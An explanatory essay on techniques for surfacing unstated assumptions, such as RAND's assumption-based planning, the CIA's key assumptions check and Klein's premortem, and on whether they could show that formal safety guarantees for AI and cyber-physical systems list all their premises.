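# Techniques for finding unstated assumptions, and whether they can check AI safety guarantees for completeness

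## Why a safety guarantee can rest on assumptions nobody wrote down

An assumption is a statement that must be true for a plan, judgment or guarantee to hold. An unstated assumption is one missing from the written list, either because nobody noticed it or because somebody preferred to leave it out. Planners and intelligence analysts have structured procedures for finding unstated assumptions, three of which are widely known. Assumption-based planning is a five-step method from the American policy research organization RAND for finding the assumptions behind an existing plan and guarding against their failure. In a key assumptions check, intelligence analysts list every premise their judgment depends on and challenge each one. In a premortem, a leader tells a team to imagine that its plan has failed, and each member writes down why.

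Techniques for finding unstated assumptions might help people who want to prove things about AI systems. A proof about a real system depends on assumptions, and anyone relying on the proof needs to know whether they have all been listed.

### Guarantees with conditions attached

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Each proposal has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. For a self-driving car, the world model might contain equations of motion, the specification might rule out collisions, and the verifier would have to prove that no command the system can give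 leads to a collision.

Researchers dispute whether anyone can prove a safety guarantee for the settings that matter most, but the result has the same form in easy and hard cases: if the assumptions hold, the property holds. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), from the programming newsletter Computer Things, gives this form as "assuming Y is true, X is also true" and calls wrong assumptions arguably the most important source of bugs in verified code.

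Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, wrote the condition as E, S ⊢ R, which means that R follows logically from E and S. R is the requirement, or what the customer wants to be true in the world. S is the specification of the machine. E describes the environment as it is regardless of what the machine does. In Jackson's elevator example, the sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. A controller that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will leave the car a quarter of an inch short of the floor. The controller cannot directly read the car's position, so the result depends on both facts about the shaft and the motor. Jackson requires R to follow from E and S "with no further knowledge of the environment".

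### What a proof checker can and cannot catch

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the premises. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), a paper on checking a neural network that drives a car, includes a toy model small enough to follow by hand. A controller sets the car's velocity v at intervals of at most T seconds, and it may choose only a velocity for which

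p + Tv > 0,

where p is the car's position. Read p as the distance to a wall, so that v is negative when the car is approaching. Between decisions the car holds a constant velocity, so its distance from the wall changes steadily from p to p + Tv. If both of those numbers are above zero, so is everything between them, and the car never touches the wall.

The proof needs three premises: the car starts away from the wall, the controller acts again within T seconds, and every velocity it orders passes the test. The proof fails if any one of them is removed, and a checker is very good at detecting this.

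For example, if T is one second and the car is 10 meters from the wall, the test allows it to approach at 9 meters per second, since 10 − 9 = 1. A second later the car is 1 meter away, only approach speeds below 1 meter per second pass the test, and the controller commands half a meter per second. In the model the car slows down instantly, because the controller sets its velocity directly. A real car that brakes at 8 meters per second squared needs about 5 meters to stop from 9 meters per second, so it hits the wall at roughly 8 meters per second even though all three premises are true.

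The proof contains no mistake. It assumes that the car reaches any ordered speed at once, but nobody wrote this as a premise because the choice of variables already implies it. The checker compares the proof with the model, which does not include braking time.

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, distinguished the relation between a program and a model from the relation between that model and the world. Proofs of correctness concern the first, and Smith complained that nobody had a theory of the second. The paper opens with a false alarm on October 5, 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. The system's designers had not predicted this, and Smith argued that a correctness proof would not have helped.

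Engineers can partly make up for missing assumptions by comparing the model with the world while the system runs. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that a safety proof covers the physical system only as far as the model is adequate, and describes ModelPlex, a method for deriving monitors from the verified model itself. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) applies ModelPlex to robots. When the observed motion departs from what the model allows, the monitor triggers a fail-safe action such as stopping. This helps when there is still time to act. In the toy case it would come too late, because the mismatch would first show up when the car was a meter from the wall and failed to slow down at once, and the fail-safe action would be to brake. A monitor can therefore reduce the harm from a missing assumption in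 some cases, but it doesn't give engineers a full list of assumptions beforehand.

In AI, "world model" can also mean the representation of its surroundings that a system learns from data. Developers build these learned models for prediction and planning, and Zou (2026) observes in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that operational assumptions and safety constraints often remain outside them. A developer who used one as the world model in a safety guarantee would probably have to reconstruct many of the assumptions afterward.

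### A test for a complete list

A list of assumptions is complete if the guaranteed property cannot fail while every item on the list is true. A way to test a list is to try to describe a situation in which every item holds and the property still fails. The collision with the wall is such a situation, and a single counterexample is enough to show that the three-item list is incomplete. Failing to think of a counterexample does not show that a list is complete, because people may not have thought hard enough.

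A valid proof already passes this test inside the model, because it rules out such situations. The difficulty is all in the premises that connect the model to the world. Suppose somebody adds "the car reaches any ordered speed at once" to the list of assumptions. The collision is then no longer a counterexample, because the new assumption is false in it. The car is no safer, but a reader can now see which assumption to reject.

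Adding the single assumption "the world behaves as the model describes" would also complete almost any list, but it would be nearly worthless because nobody could check it. A list is useful only if it is complete and its items are specific enough to investigate.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is among the most careful published lists of assumptions. It covers what the correctness proofs of the seL4 operating-system kernel depend on, including about 340 lines of assembly code on one type of processor, about 1,200 lines of boot code, and the good behavior of devices that can write to memory directly. One item is nearly a catch-all, that the hardware works "as the formal model predicts", although neighboring items break parts of this down. Two assumptions are kept off the list as different in kind: that the underlying logic is consistent, and that the prover checked this proof correctly. The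 developers describe being able to state an exhaustive list as a main benefit of having a proof. On virtual memory, however, they write that readers have to trust them to have found all the necessary conditions, because the machine-checked proof "doesn't force us to be complete at this point".

Software can list some of the assumptions behind a proof, but not those that nobody expressed in the proof's formal language. *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects* (2026) describes audits that show which written assumptions a given proof used and which ones no proof needs. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, has a command that prints the axioms behind a theorem. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits used a bug to get Lean to accept a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The compiled version of a text-slicing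 function gave a different answer from its logical definition, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. The command still worked as intended. The axioms it printed included an extra one that adds the compiler to the things a user must trust, which gave a careful reader reason to be suspicious.

### Missing, false or vague

A list of assumptions can let its readers down in three ways, and only one of them is a fault of completeness.

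An assumption can be *missing* from a proof's stated premises. Binary search, a standard way to find an item in a list, has the stated premise that the list is sorted. Computer Things recounts how informal proofs of its correctness also treated integers as unbounded, when in many programming languages a large enough sum overflows. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a newer case. AI agents had written a compression library in Lean and proved that decompressing any compressed input returns the original, with the one written premise that the input is smaller than a gigabyte. The blogger then had another AI agent put the code through more than 105 million test runs. These found no memory faults in the Lean application code, but they did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs, and a crash in a file parser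 that nobody had verified. A crafted file of 156 bytes was enough to trigger the runtime fault, and both problems are unrelated to the gigabyte premise.

An assumption can be *listed but false*. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) examined proofs for FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices, and found one that fixed the length of a network packet at an invalid value. As a result, the proof covered only 10.76% of the code it was meant to cover. The assumption was written in the file, and measuring coverage would have exposed it. seL4's confidentiality proof also relies on a false assumption, that the hardware model captures every channel through which information can leak, but the developers acknowledge that it doesn't, since timing channels are outside the proof.

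An assumption can also be *too vague to check*. Jackson traces a contributory cause of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to a vague requirement. The control panel was supposed to show whether a certain valve was shut. Instead, it showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve, and the valve was open. Nobody had specified which observable fact "shut" referred to, so the mistake was easy to make. Even if "The indicator shows the state of the valve" had been on a list of assumptions, two engineers could have approved it while understanding it differently.

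Testing can show that a stated assumption is false, and careful definition can fix a vague one, but a missing assumption can't be tested or defined until somebody thinks of it.

The categories sometimes overlap. Computer Things classifies the binary search bug as a proof of the wrong property, but grants that it could equally be called a broken assumption, namely that integers cannot overflow. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a similar case in security software that AI coding agents wrote and proved correct. One encryption routine encoded two bits per coefficient, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The code passed every proof because the specification contained the same error, and only tests against known answers for the larger versions revealed it. The faulty assumption was that the specification matched the published standard,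 and whether it counts as false or missing depends on whether it was on the list of assumptions.

Cases like this may become more common as AI systems write specifications as well as code. *Grading the Graders* (2026) argues that every verification scheme checks some things and takes others for granted, and that gaps in completeness are always among the things taken for granted. In that paper's system, the language model under test declared the condition to verify. The checker verified that condition correctly, but the condition itself may have been wrong.

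### Scoring a search for assumptions

Two measures describe how well a technique finds assumptions. Recall is the share of the relevant assumptions that the technique finds. Precision is the share of the items it produces that are relevant assumptions. If a guarantee has 20 relevant assumptions and a team's session produces 15 items, 12 of them relevant, recall is 12/20, or 60%, and precision is 12/15, or 80%.

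Recall matters more than precision for judging completeness. A technique with 95% recall would still miss one assumption in 20, and one can be enough to break the guarantee. Precision also matters because somebody has to investigate each assumption the technique produces. A team could raise its recall by listing everything from metal fatigue to meteor strikes, but the list would be too long to investigate.

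Precision is fairly easy to estimate because experts can judge each assumption the search finds. Recall also requires the total number of relevant assumptions, and anyone who had the full list would not need the search. There may not even be a single total. *AutoAssumption* (2026) describes a system in which a language model splits an algorithm into assumptions so that Lean can check a proof from them. It reports that these assumptions are not canonical: some can be stated at several levels of detail, some stay implicit, and a second attempt could produce a different set that still supports the proof. For example, "the brakes work" could count as one assumption or a dozen. A list of assumptions about the physical world may also never be final because, according to Jackson, a general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions.

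An experimenter can partly measure how well a technique finds unstated assumptions by deleting known items from a list of assumptions and counting how many a team recovers, or by waiting to see which assumptions fail in practice. Both methods measure recall only against assumptions that somebody eventually identified. A technique could do well on those and still be poor at finding the ones nobody has thought of, which a guarantee's users most need to know about.

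## How assumption-based planning works

RAND developed assumption-based planning while helping the US Army with Army 21, a planning exercise that looked as far as 30 years ahead. The Army's planners had been projecting important trends forward, describing the most likely future world and planning for it. Dewar, Builder and colleagues argue in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993) that this method is a good foundation when that world has at least about a 50 percent chance of coming about. No single 30-year forecast is that reliable, and after the Cold War ended the Army could not rely on even much shorter forecasts.

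RAND's alternative was to start with what the current plan assumes, which planners can know today. Davis (2012), in a review of RAND's work on planning under uncertainty, describes the basic idea as having "fierce critics" study a plan. The method examines an existing plan and does not produce a new one. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a 2002 textbook that shares its main title with the 1993 report, Dewar calls it a "post-planning" tool for reducing avoidable surprises.

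### The five steps

Planners first list the plan's important assumptions. Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as "an assertion about some characteristic of the future" that underlies what an organization does or plans to do, whether people regard it as a fact or a judgment. An assumption is important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. The 2002 book says "load-bearing" instead, which is clearer because "important" has an unusual meaning here. For example, the Army had spent a great deal of energy and money preparing to fight alongside other nations' forces, but the assumption that it would fight with allies did not count as important, because the Army would operate the same way if it fought alone. "Our long-range weapons will be militarily effective" did count, because the Army's concept would be in serious trouble if that were false.

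The second step is to identify which important assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could make them fail within the period the plan covers. Planners have to consider what could happen, not only what they expect. For Army 21, RAND asked 16 experts to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep and having to guess the Army's new roles and missions. Before guessing, each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. RAND was more interested in the questions than the guesses, because the questions listed changes that the experts considered possible and relevant to the Army. One question was whether there had been breakthroughs in weapons technology, and RAND matched it to the assumption about long-range weapons. The team matched questions to assumptions in discussion sessions, and Dewar and colleagues admit that they had no systematic procedure for it.

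In the third step, planners choose signposts. Dewar and colleagues define a signpost as an event, or the crossing of a threshold, that clearly shows an assumption has become more or less likely to fail. For the long-range weapons, one signpost was a foreign demonstration of technology that could defeat precision guidance or stealth. Other assumptions were harder to monitor. One was that the Army would keep a primary role in maintaining global stability. A workshop could not find any single event that would clearly signal the end of that role, since United Nations peacekeepers might step into one conflict, or several, without settling whether the Army had lost it.

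The fourth step is to choose shaping actions, which an organization takes now to control an assumption's vulnerability. Planners usually want to keep the assumption true, but they sometimes discover that they would prefer it to fail. The Army's main shaping action for its long-range weapons was to spend enough on research into countermeasures and ways of defeating them.

The fifth step is to choose hedging actions, which prepare the organization for an assumption's failure. RAND strongly recommends describing in detail a world in which the assumption has failed, planning for that world, and then picking out the parts of the plan that cannot wait. In the 1993 report's picnic example, hedges against rain include clearing a space indoors and putting the barbecue under the eaves. Dewar's book uses the example of an unreliable car to distinguish hedging from the previous step, shaping. Repairing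 the car before a dinner date is a shaping action, and asking a neighbor about borrowing another is a hedge.

The 1993 report takes a business example from Peter Schwartz's account of planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic that made sense only if gas prices stayed high. Its planners worried that political reform in the Soviet Union might open Western Europe to cheap Soviet gas. They identified possible reformers, including Mikhail Gorbachev, as signposts. As hedges, they worked to cut the platform's cost and avoided overinvesting in new oil fields.

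RAND also recommends a shortcut. If a team has M pairs, each joining an assumption to one way it might fail, there are 2^M − 1 combinations of failures, or 1,023 for ten pairs. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to consider each pair separately unless a particular combination clearly has special effects. This is sensible for a small planning staff, but it is a weakness for safety because a hedge against one failure may depend on another assumption. For example, a backup sensor doesn't help if the same fault disables both sensors.

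An organization can stop after any of the steps, and the last three need only the results of the first two. The later steps all depend on the first, because an organization won't set a signpost or plan a hedge for an assumption it hasn't listed.

### Four kinds of assumption

Dewar and colleagues divide assumptions into explicit and implicit, and divide each of those again.

| Kind | How it arises | Army example |
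|---|---|---|
| Explicit, directed | A higher authority tells the planners to assume it | NATO will still exist in 15 years |
| Explicit, elected | The planners choose it and write it down | No major nuclear exchange will occur in the planning period |
| Implicit, unrecognized | Nobody notices it | The United States will have at least parity in long-range weapons with any enemy |
| Implicit, suppressed | Somebody prefers to leave it unsaid | There will still be a separate Army in 15 years |

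A directed assumption is easy to find but may be hard to challenge. Marshall (2011), in *The Joker Is Wild*, quotes American joint military doctrine under which commanders should treat a higher headquarters' assumptions as true unless they have proof to the contrary, but should challenge any that look unrealistic.

A search aimed at oversights will not necessarily bring suppressed assumptions into the open. RAND describes its method as "agnostic" about whether they should stay suppressed, and recommends that planners review them occasionally, in private if necessary. A private review may be enough for an army, which writes its own plan and lives with the results, but people who rely on a safety guarantee written by an outside organization need to see the suppressed assumptions too.

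### Finding the implicit ones

RAND's basic technique is to take each commitment in the plan and ask what would have to be true of the world for it to be the right choice. This is most useful when the plan could reasonably have said something else. An army that writes "We will stress offensive operations" could have stressed defense instead, so it must have had some reason for its choice. A statement like "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is not much use, because no army would aim for low-quality soldiers.

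Asking the same question of the toy proof about the car and the wall would have exposed its missing premise. The proof lets the controller set the velocity directly, which is right only if the car reaches any commanded speed instantly.

The technique depends on choices, so it does poorly on a plan that avoids them. RAND tried it on an early version of the Army's equipment modernization plan, which ranked everything the Army would want if money were unlimited. The results were unsatisfactory because the list covered almost anything that could happen, which made the assumptions behind it too general to be interesting. Dewar and colleagues concluded that important assumptions do not become visible until somebody has made the difficult choices. By that standard, a finished proof should be a good candidate, since the people who wrote it have already decided what to model and what to leave out.

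After someone proposes an implicit assumption, it is also hard to show that the plan makes it, because the people who wrote the plan never stated it and may deny it. RAND tells planners to build a case from the weight of evidence. To show that the Army was assuming its long-range weapons would work, they would note where in the documents the concept relied on the weapons, how it would suffer without them, and that the documents never discussed what to do if the weapons failed. They can also use interviews with the plan's writers, speeches, testimony, earlier studies and what people say in meetings.

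A later RAND project made the search for assumptions more mechanical. In 1995 a general asked RAND to test Force XXI, the Army's concept for its operations in the early 21st century. In *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, Dewar, Isaacson and Leed first sorted the sentences of the main Force XXI document into claims about the world and actions by the Army. Most sentences of both kinds contained "will". They found the rest by looking for "can" and "may" and, for Army actions, also "must" and "therefore". Then they tried to connect every action to a claim about the world that would justify it.

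An action left without a justification pointed to an implicit assumption. For example, the Army planned to develop better measures against fratricide, the accidental killing of its own troops, but the document gave no reason. RAND supplied two reasons: soldiers would find it increasingly hard to tell friend from foe, and the public would tolerate fewer friendly casualties. The Army also planned, without explanation, to link sensors directly to weapons. This implied that a shorter time between detecting a target and firing is always better. RAND noted that this could stop being true if soldiers no longer had time to check whom they were firing at.

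The procedure also turned up claims about the world that the document did not link to any action, such as the claim that Asia would need the most attention. One person had suggested this in a comment on a draft, and Army planners widely rejected the idea.

This version is valuable because a second person can repeat it line by line and see where the results differ. However, it finds only assumptions that a written action visibly depends on. Dewar, Isaacson and Leed also drew implicit assumptions from their general impression of the documents.

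Marshall, a retired brigadier general, applies a similar approach to a plan for evacuating American citizens from a foreign country. One task is to move people from collection points to a safe haven. For each task, Marshall asks what happens if its conditions fail, and finds that the plan assumes evacuees can reach the collection points, the safe haven will be available, and there will be enough ships or aircraft. None of these assumptions is obscure. Marshall complains that joint doctrine stressed the importance of assumptions but gave little guidance on how to develop or manage them.

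### The Army 21 list

RAND's main worked example is the AirLand Battle-Future Umbrella Concept, a draft concept for Army doctrine dated September 1990. The RAND team extracted about two dozen assumptions from the documents and discussed them with the people who had written the concept. The two groups agreed on a list of 23, of which 15 were explicit in the documents and eight, about a third, were implicit.

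The 1993 report prints a sample of nine assumptions. In retrospect, Dewar and colleagues thought that only the implicit ones were arguably important, as they define the term. This is plausibly because planners who write an assumption down have already thought about it, and have often arranged the plan so that less depends on it. If that is common, the explicit assumptions on a list are a poor guide to the risk from the implicit ones.

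The sample is small, and RAND both chose and judged it. Requiring the authors' agreement may also have shortened the list, since they could refuse to acknowledge an assumption they preferred to suppress. Nobody had an independent count of the concept's implicit assumptions, so the eight cannot be used to calculate recall.

### Whether a team can know it has finished

The 1993 report says its method is "predicated on identifying all an organization's important assumptions", but that "it is clearly not possible to know when you have them all". Thorough and thoughtful planners will find more assumptions. Planners who repeat the exercise will also find more, because an important assumption stays on the list for the next planning cycle unless events overtake it, so the list tends to grow. By 2002 the aim was more modest. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), the publisher's page for Dewar's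 book, describes a tool for identifying "as many of the assumptions" as possible, and the book says a planner cannot hope to find every way a plan could fail.

Dewar's book sensibly suggests that planners look for more assumptions by showing their list to somebody new with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of". The newcomer will often add something obvious, and Dewar reports that some of the most critical implicit assumptions come to light this way.

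A second group can find many assumptions that the first group missed, as happened with Force XXI. RAND's team listed 51 explicit and 21 implicit assumptions, and the Army sent the list to its planners for comment. More than 80 percent replied, and they proposed about three dozen more implicit assumptions. An important one was that the Army would be able to afford Force XXI.

RAND had confirmed its own 21 with the people responsible for the concept, but the additions still needed that check. If all of the roughly 36 additions were sound, RAND's team had found 21 of 57 implicit assumptions, or 37 percent. If half were sound, it had found 21 of 39, or 54 percent. Either way, the true share could only have been lower, because both groups may have missed others. These percentages measure the team's list rather than the whole method, which included asking the planners. They suggest that a careful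 list by a single expert team, even one that includes the method's inventor, can be far from complete.

Dewar and colleagues wrote that missing some potentially important assumptions in one planning cycle matters much less than working on the most important of those already identified. This is reasonable for a plan, because the Army will revise it in a few years, and a plan with one bad assumption may only need repairs.

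A guarantee tolerates omissions less well than a plan, since one missing premise can void it however carefully people have checked the others. Ranking premises by importance does not help much, because once the unused ones are removed from a proof, all the rest are load-bearing. Some are still more vulnerable than others, so investigators can use a ranking to decide where to start, but not to decide that they have checked enough.

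RAND's claim carries over to guarantees whose failures people can survive and repair. The developers of a compression library can fix a fault, add the missing premise and prove the result again, which is much like a planning cycle. If the first failure would be the disaster that the guarantee was supposed to rule out, developers would have no later cycle in which to add the missing premise.

Planners can also depend less on an incomplete list of assumptions. Davis argues that major surprises will happen despite good planning, so organizations also need general capabilities that aren't tied to any particular forecast. Davis adds that showing policymakers a list of assumptions and then presenting results is inadequate, even when the policymakers find every assumption reasonable. Analysts should also identify hedges. The nearest equivalent for a guarantee is a safety margin. If the toy car's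 controller had to keep 10 meters in reserve, a car approaching at 9 meters per second would have had room for its 5 meters of braking, even though nobody had considered the brakes.

### How RAND judged its own method

RAND did not test whether assumption-based planning leads to better outcomes, because, according to Dewar and colleagues' 1993 report, nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. Watching one plan over many years cannot prove it either, unless there is a competing plan to compare it with. They proposed judging a method by whether planners find it useful, and by that standard they called assumption-based planning a success. Planners had used it for Army doctrine and personnel, and other parts of the Army were considering it.

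Their argument is a good reason not to test outcomes, but it does not apply to testing the first step, since a trial on a document with known assumptions deleted would take only days. Usefulness is a weak substitute for recall, because planners who find ten valuable assumptions will be pleased with the exercise whether they have missed none or 20. A method's popularity does not establish its recall either, although Davis described this one in 2012 as well honed and frequently used.

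Dewar's book adds case histories of the method, whose users by 2002 included all four of the large American military services, at least two foreign militaries, a water district and a Fortune 100 company, though many of these applications were proprietary. Dewar admits that it is difficult to count the surprises a method has prevented, but says this one typically finds at least one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000, for instance, RAND staff told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The market turned before the company had fully considered the alternative, and Dewar concludes that it was not entirely prepared for the downturn, though not entirely surprised by it either.

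The book's other main example is the assumption about American long-range weapons, which Dewar credits with prompting changes to Army doctrine. Dewar dates that discovery to 1987, but the 1993 report draws the assumption from the 1990 concept, so at least some details changed between the two accounts. Taken at face value, both cases are evidence that experienced planners overlook assumptions that outsiders can find. Neither case includes a count of the assumptions the outsiders overlooked, and such a count is also hard to get from finished documents like those RAND examined in its 2016 review of intelligence products.

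RAND later tried the method on American counterterrorism strategy, where people disagree about the goals as well as the facts. Aaron, Trujillo and colleagues (2008) report on two sets of workshops held to find out whether assumption-based planning could help contentious groups debate the alternatives more systematically. This extended the method from checking one organization's plan to comparing rival strategies. However, the workshops tested the method as an aid to debate, and a list of assumptions can greatly improve a debate even when it is missing several.

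Aaron and colleagues also describe assumption-based planning as the foundation for a family of quantitative methods. Davis explains a RAND technique for exploring uncertainty in which analysts build a computer model, run a strategy through many possible futures, and search the results for the conditions under which it fails. In a study of water management, 75 percent of the futures that the strategy could not handle fell in two regions of the model, which the analysts could describe with three variables: population growth, natural conservation and the cost of efficiency. Since the computer varies all the inputs together, it can examine the combinations of failures that the 1993 report told planners to skip. But it can vary only the inputs that somebody has put in the model, so, like a proof checker, it cannot examine an assumption that nobody thought to represent.

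## How the key assumptions check and the premortem work

Assumption-based planning starts with a plan, whose decisions must have had reasons. Intelligence analysts more often write judgments, such as "Country X is unlikely to attack Country Y this year", and everyone in the office may accept a premise of the judgment without noticing that they are assuming it. The CIA's key assumptions check grew out of a failure of this kind.

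### From linchpins to a standard check

In the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, CIA analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war in the near term. In *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, Jack Davis (2002) traces this judgment to the assumption that Iraq needed several years to recover from its long war with Iran. (This Davis, who practiced and taught analysis at the CIA, is not the Davis who reviewed RAND's planning methods.) Analysts shared the assumption so widely that they rarely examined it, and they did not recognize how heavily their conclusion depended on it.

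Douglas MacEachin, who headed the CIA's analysts from 1993 to 1995, thought they were competing to make the final prediction when they should have been examining the case for it. He promoted linchpin analysis instead, in which analysts name the drivers, the uncertain factors most likely to decide the outcome, and state their assumptions about them. These assumptions are called linchpins and are close to what RAND calls load-bearing assumptions. Analysts also look for signposts, much as RAND's planners do, and for triggers, which are plausible events that could invalidate a linchpin.

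According to *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023), MacEachin ordered workshops on the method for managers and a series of notes for analysts. The notes were on the agency's website by 2001 (CIA, 2001). In a hypothetical example from the notes, the driver is the loyalty of a country's military, the linchpin is that the military will probably keep supporting the government, and the conclusion is that the opposition is unlikely to seriously threaten the government over the next year. To find drivers, analysts list the important variables that they cannot know with certainty, then ask which ones would have to change for them to reach a different conclusion.

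A weakness of starting this way is that it directs analysts to things they already consider uncertain. The notes even describe linchpin assumptions as debatable by definition, yet the assumption about Iraq did so much damage because hardly anybody was debating it.

The key assumptions check also covers premises that analysts have accepted as true, often without realizing it. It is the first of the 12 techniques in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a handbook of structured analytic techniques. A version of the handbook existed by March 2008, when the Defense Intelligence Agency published *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) as a companion to it.

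The CIA handbook lists strategic assumptions that analysts failed to challenge, including that Japan would avoid all-out war in 1941 and that India would not test a nuclear weapon in 1998. For the 1973 surprise attack on Israel, it lists the assumption that the Arab states lacked the coordination to carry one out. An essay by Jack Davis, reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016), emphasizes a different assumption, that Egypt would need several years to rebuild its air force before it could attack. Egypt's leaders planned to use Soviet-supplied surface-to-air missiles instead. Both accounts may be right, because a judgment can have several false premises, and investigators who find one after a failure may not have found them all.

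The air force assumption also closely resembles the later one about Iraq. In both cases, analysts assumed that a country would finish recovering from its last war before starting another.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets common standards for their reports in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015, since amended). Under the directive, reports should state an assumption explicitly when it is "the linchpin of an argument" or bridges an important gap in the information, and should explain what follows if the assumption is wrong. The directive doesn't prescribe a technique for finding assumptions or ask for a complete list. A reviewer can easily see whether a report labels its assumptions, but will find it much harder to notice a missing one.

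Analysts did not always follow the standard, even several years after MacEachin's reforms. India's 1998 nuclear test surprised the agencies, although the new Indian government had promised in its campaign to resume testing. Two official reviews then criticized analysts and managers for paying too little attention to checking assumptions. A RAND report on analytic tradecraft quotes a Senate committee that blamed the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons partly on "a series of failures, particularly in analytic tradecraft".

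### The four steps of the check

One analyst or a team can carry out the check in an hour or two, preferably at the start of a project and again before the judgment is final. *Key Assumptions Check*, an online summary of the technique, gives four steps:

1. Write down the current judgment where everyone can see it.
2. State every premise, written or unwritten, that must be true for the judgment to hold.
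3. Challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it holds under all conditions.
4. Keep only the premises that must be true, and consider what information would show that one of them had failed.

The Iraq judgment shows how demanding the second step is. "Iraq needs several years to recover" implies that Iraq will not attack only if analysts also assume something like "a country that has not recovered will not start a war". That assumption was arguably the weaker of the two, because a government with a ruined economy may see a rich neighbor as the solution. An analyst who wrote down only the first premise could have challenged it, found good evidence for it, and kept the wrong conclusion. Asking whether the conclusion follows from the listed premises would have shown that a premise was missing.

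For each premise, analysts ask how confident they are in it and why, and what circumstances or information might undermine it. They ask whether they have been treating an uncertainty as settled, and whether the premise could have been true in the past but be less so now. They also ask whether the judgment would change significantly if the premise were wrong.

An analyst can ask these questions only about a premise that is already on the list. In the second step, analysts are told to state their unwritten premises, but they get no procedure for finding them. RAND's Force XXI team at least had a rule for going through a document line by line. In a later version of the check, which IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check* attributes to a 2015 book by Beebe and Pherson, outsiders join the group to brainstorm assumptions. The group then sorts the assumptions into supported, uncertain and unsupported.

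A customer's question can also contain an assumption. The Defense Intelligence Agency's handbook gives "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" as an example of a badly framed question. An analyst who answers it and then lists the answer's premises might consider whether satellite images and informants are reliable, but overlook the premise that there are weapons to find. The handbook recommends restating the question in several ways, including as its opposite, before starting work. Safety specifications can introduce assumptions in the same way, since people proving that a system has a property may assume it is the right property to prove.

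### The Washington sniper

The CIA handbook illustrates the check with the sniper attacks around Washington, D.C., in 2002. Investigators worked from a description of a single white man with military training who drove a white van. The example divides this description into five premises and assesses each one. The last column of the table adds what turned out to be true.

| Premise | Assessment in the example | Outcome |
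|---|---|---|
| The sniper is male | Highly likely but not certain | True |
| The sniper is acting alone | Highly likely but not certain | False; there was an accomplice |
| The sniper is white | Likely, but with some risk in ruling out other suspects | False; the sniper was Black |
| The sniper has military training | Possible, but not a reason to exclude untrained suspects | True of the older attacker, an Army veteran |
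| The sniper drives a white van | A credible witness, but more than 70,000 white vans in the Washington suburbs | False; a blue Chevrolet Caprice |

The assessment of the van is the most useful. White vans were so common that a witness to almost any shooting could have noticed one nearby, so even an accurate sighting was weak evidence. An officer who treated the van as a fact would have had a reason to ignore a blue sedan. The check only has to stop investigators from excluding suspects because of a doubtful assumption, which they can do without guessing that the car was a Caprice.

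The CIA wrote this example after the arrests, when everybody knew which premises had failed. Investigators at the time held many other premises, most of them presumably true, and could not have known which ones most deserved their attention. The CIA's ratings would not have reliably helped them find the errors either, because "acting alone", which was false, received the same rating as "male", which was true.

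All five premises were also part of a description that investigators had already stated. Dividing it up takes little more than careful reading, so the example illustrates the third step of the check much better than the second. An unstated premise might have been that the sniper had to leave the vehicle to shoot. The attackers had altered the Caprice so that one of them could fire from inside the trunk. Splitting "a white man in a white van" into parts would not have revealed that premise.

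Software can do part of the check on a finished report. *Key Assumptions Check* describes a 2025 trial in which Scott Roberts had a language model look for assumptions in a report on North Korean information technology workers. The program gave the model one piece of the report at a time and then merged the results. The program produced about 30 assumptions "of varying quality". Some were claims supported by evidence elsewhere in the report, which the model had not seen when it read them. This mistake lowers precision, and a model that can read a whole report at once should make it less often. The trial gives no estimate of recall.

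### How a premortem works

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the premortem for project teams. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) starts from the problem that people are reluctant to voice reservations during planning, when doing so would help most.

After the team has been briefed on the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For the next few minutes, everyone silently writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally consider impolitic to mention. They then go around the room, starting with the project manager, each reading out one new reason at a time until all of them have been recorded. Afterward, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan. Military versions limit the exercise to half an hour and forbid people to evaluate ideas as they come up, even by rolling their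 eyes.

In a premortem at one very large company, an executive wrote that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed because interest faded when the chief executive retired. Another attributed the imagined failure to a government agency's policy changes, which had weakened the business case. These reasons exposed the assumptions that the next chief executive would support the project and that the agency's policies would stay favorable. In a premortem at another organization, a senior executive suggested that a research project had run out of time to prepare its business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time constraints in the 90-minute kickoff meeting. The project manager changed the plan to fit the company's schedule.

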